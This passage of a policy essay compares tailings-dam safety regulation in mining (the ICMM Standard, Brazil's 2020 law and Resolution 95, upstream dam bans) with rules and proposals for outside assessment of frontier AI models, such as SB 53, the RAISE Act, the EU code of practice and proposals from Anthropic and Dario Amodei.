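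Erica Schoenberger, a professor emerita at Johns Hopkins University, told Mining Technology that the standards may be fine and that the problem is "holding companies to them". She wants governments to demand much larger financial bonds, and she wants companies to pay for communities to hire their own experts. Hiring these experts would be cheap, and the operator could not quietly ignore their reviews.

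The industry replies that the work is slow for practical reasons. Emma Gagen, ICMM's director of data and research, told CIM Magazine that the Standard "sets a very high bar" and that companies cannot work on every requirement at once. For example, a mine has to identify the ways its dam could fail, then map a breach, and only then assign the dam a class. Davy adds that few consultants have deep expertise in tailings. These are good explanations for a missed deadline, but they don't explain why companies should go on judging their own conformance. The shortage of experts is also an argument for having fewer dangerous dams to review.

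### What Brazil did by law

Brazil's Congress strengthened the national dam safety law in 2020, drawing partly on the Standard while it was still being prepared. The mining agency then used the Standard as a technical reference for its Resolution 95 of 2022, which covers independent review, risk assessment, emergency planning and transparency. Under the resolution, companies that adopt the Standard get credit in the agency's rating of how well they manage their dams. But IISD stresses that even certification under the Standard would not exempt a company from any Brazilian requirement. According to IISD, the agency considers voluntary codes informative but not sufficient.

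The law also goes further than the Standard. It bans upstream dams and requires owners to take existing ones out of service. It forbids new mining dams where a breach would reach people too quickly for rescuers to help. Fines can reach 1 billion reais. The state of Minas Gerais, where both the Fundão and Brumadinho dams stood, also requires operators to provide a financial guarantee.

Chile banned upstream dams in 1970 and Peru in 2014. The usual argument against a worldwide ban, given by IISD, is that these dams may be adequate in dry regions. The survey results weaken that argument somewhat, because upstream dams had more reported problems even in well-governed countries.

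Unlike a review, removing a dam works even if nobody notices the flaw. If 20 upstream dams each had a 1 in 200 chance of failing in any year, one would fail every ten years on average. Reviews that halved the risk would reduce that to one every twenty years for as long as the dams stood. If the owners instead removed all 20 after ten years, with no better reviews in the meantime, the expected total would be one failure. Beyond twenty years, removal would result in fewer expected failures than reviews, and the difference would keep growing.

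Removal is slow, though, and digging into loose, wet tailings can set off the collapse it is meant to prevent. Most owners in Minas Gerais missed the original deadline of February 2022 and had to negotiate new ones. Vale expects its programme to run until 2035, and the remaining dams will need good reviewers until then.

An AI developer can sometimes remove a hazard as well, for example by leaving detailed material on dangerous pathogens out of a model's training data. This leaves less for the outside evaluator to find and the filters to block. The evaluator would still have to check that the model hadn't learned the same information from other sources.

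### Outside assessment in AI law

AI rules are at an earlier stage than mining's, and most of them require developers to describe outside assessment, not to obtain it:

| Rule or proposal | Outside assessment | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar disclosure; no compulsory audit | The developer |
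| EU code of practice (2025) | Signatories use independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer; EU regulators can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (October 2026) | Evaluators need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Dario Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Compulsory outside testing, with evaluators inside companies | The government could block risky training |

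Under SB 53, a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider tested its model. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a false statement. An early version of the RAISE Act would have required yearly outside audits, but the legislature dropped them. Under both laws, outsiders therefore get about what they get from ICMM's members, which is the company's own description, though a company can be penalized for lying in it.

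Under the stricter EU code, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and could find nobody qualified. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could become the usual case. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. But the AI Act still binds Meta, and a company that doesn't sign has to show regulators that it complies in some other way. Where governments have not legislated, a mining company that turns down the Standard has no such obligation.

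The American proposals differ over who may assess a model and who can stop one. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

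The decision not to license evaluators has some merit. The mining industry waited more than four years for its institute and still has no accredited auditors, so a law that allowed only licensed evaluators might produce no audits for just as long. The risk is that temporary reliance on unlicensed evaluators becomes permanent. Congress could let unlicensed evaluators start at once, have a public agency recheck a sample of their work, and set a date after which only accredited evaluators may sign off.

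The test for blocking a model is harder to defend. At Brumadinho, nobody could have shown an imminent risk in January 2019, even knowing that the factor of safety was 1.09. Two months later, Brazil's regulator could halt work at other dams because the burden of proof lay with the operators. It did not have to show that any dam was about to collapse. If a dangerous model fails as abruptly as a brittle dam, a government that must first prove that the danger is imminent will usually act too late. A power to stop any release on suspicion would also have drawbacks, especially if officials used it against companies they disliked, so a court should be able to review the decision quickly afterwards.

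Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further than his company's draft. Besides outside testing and a government power to block risky training, he proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The cost of the Standard creates a similar problem for small miners, and an AI law could reduce that problem by applying only to the most capable models. The wait would be about as long as the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic, which is enough for one serious review if the evaluators already have access when the wait begins.
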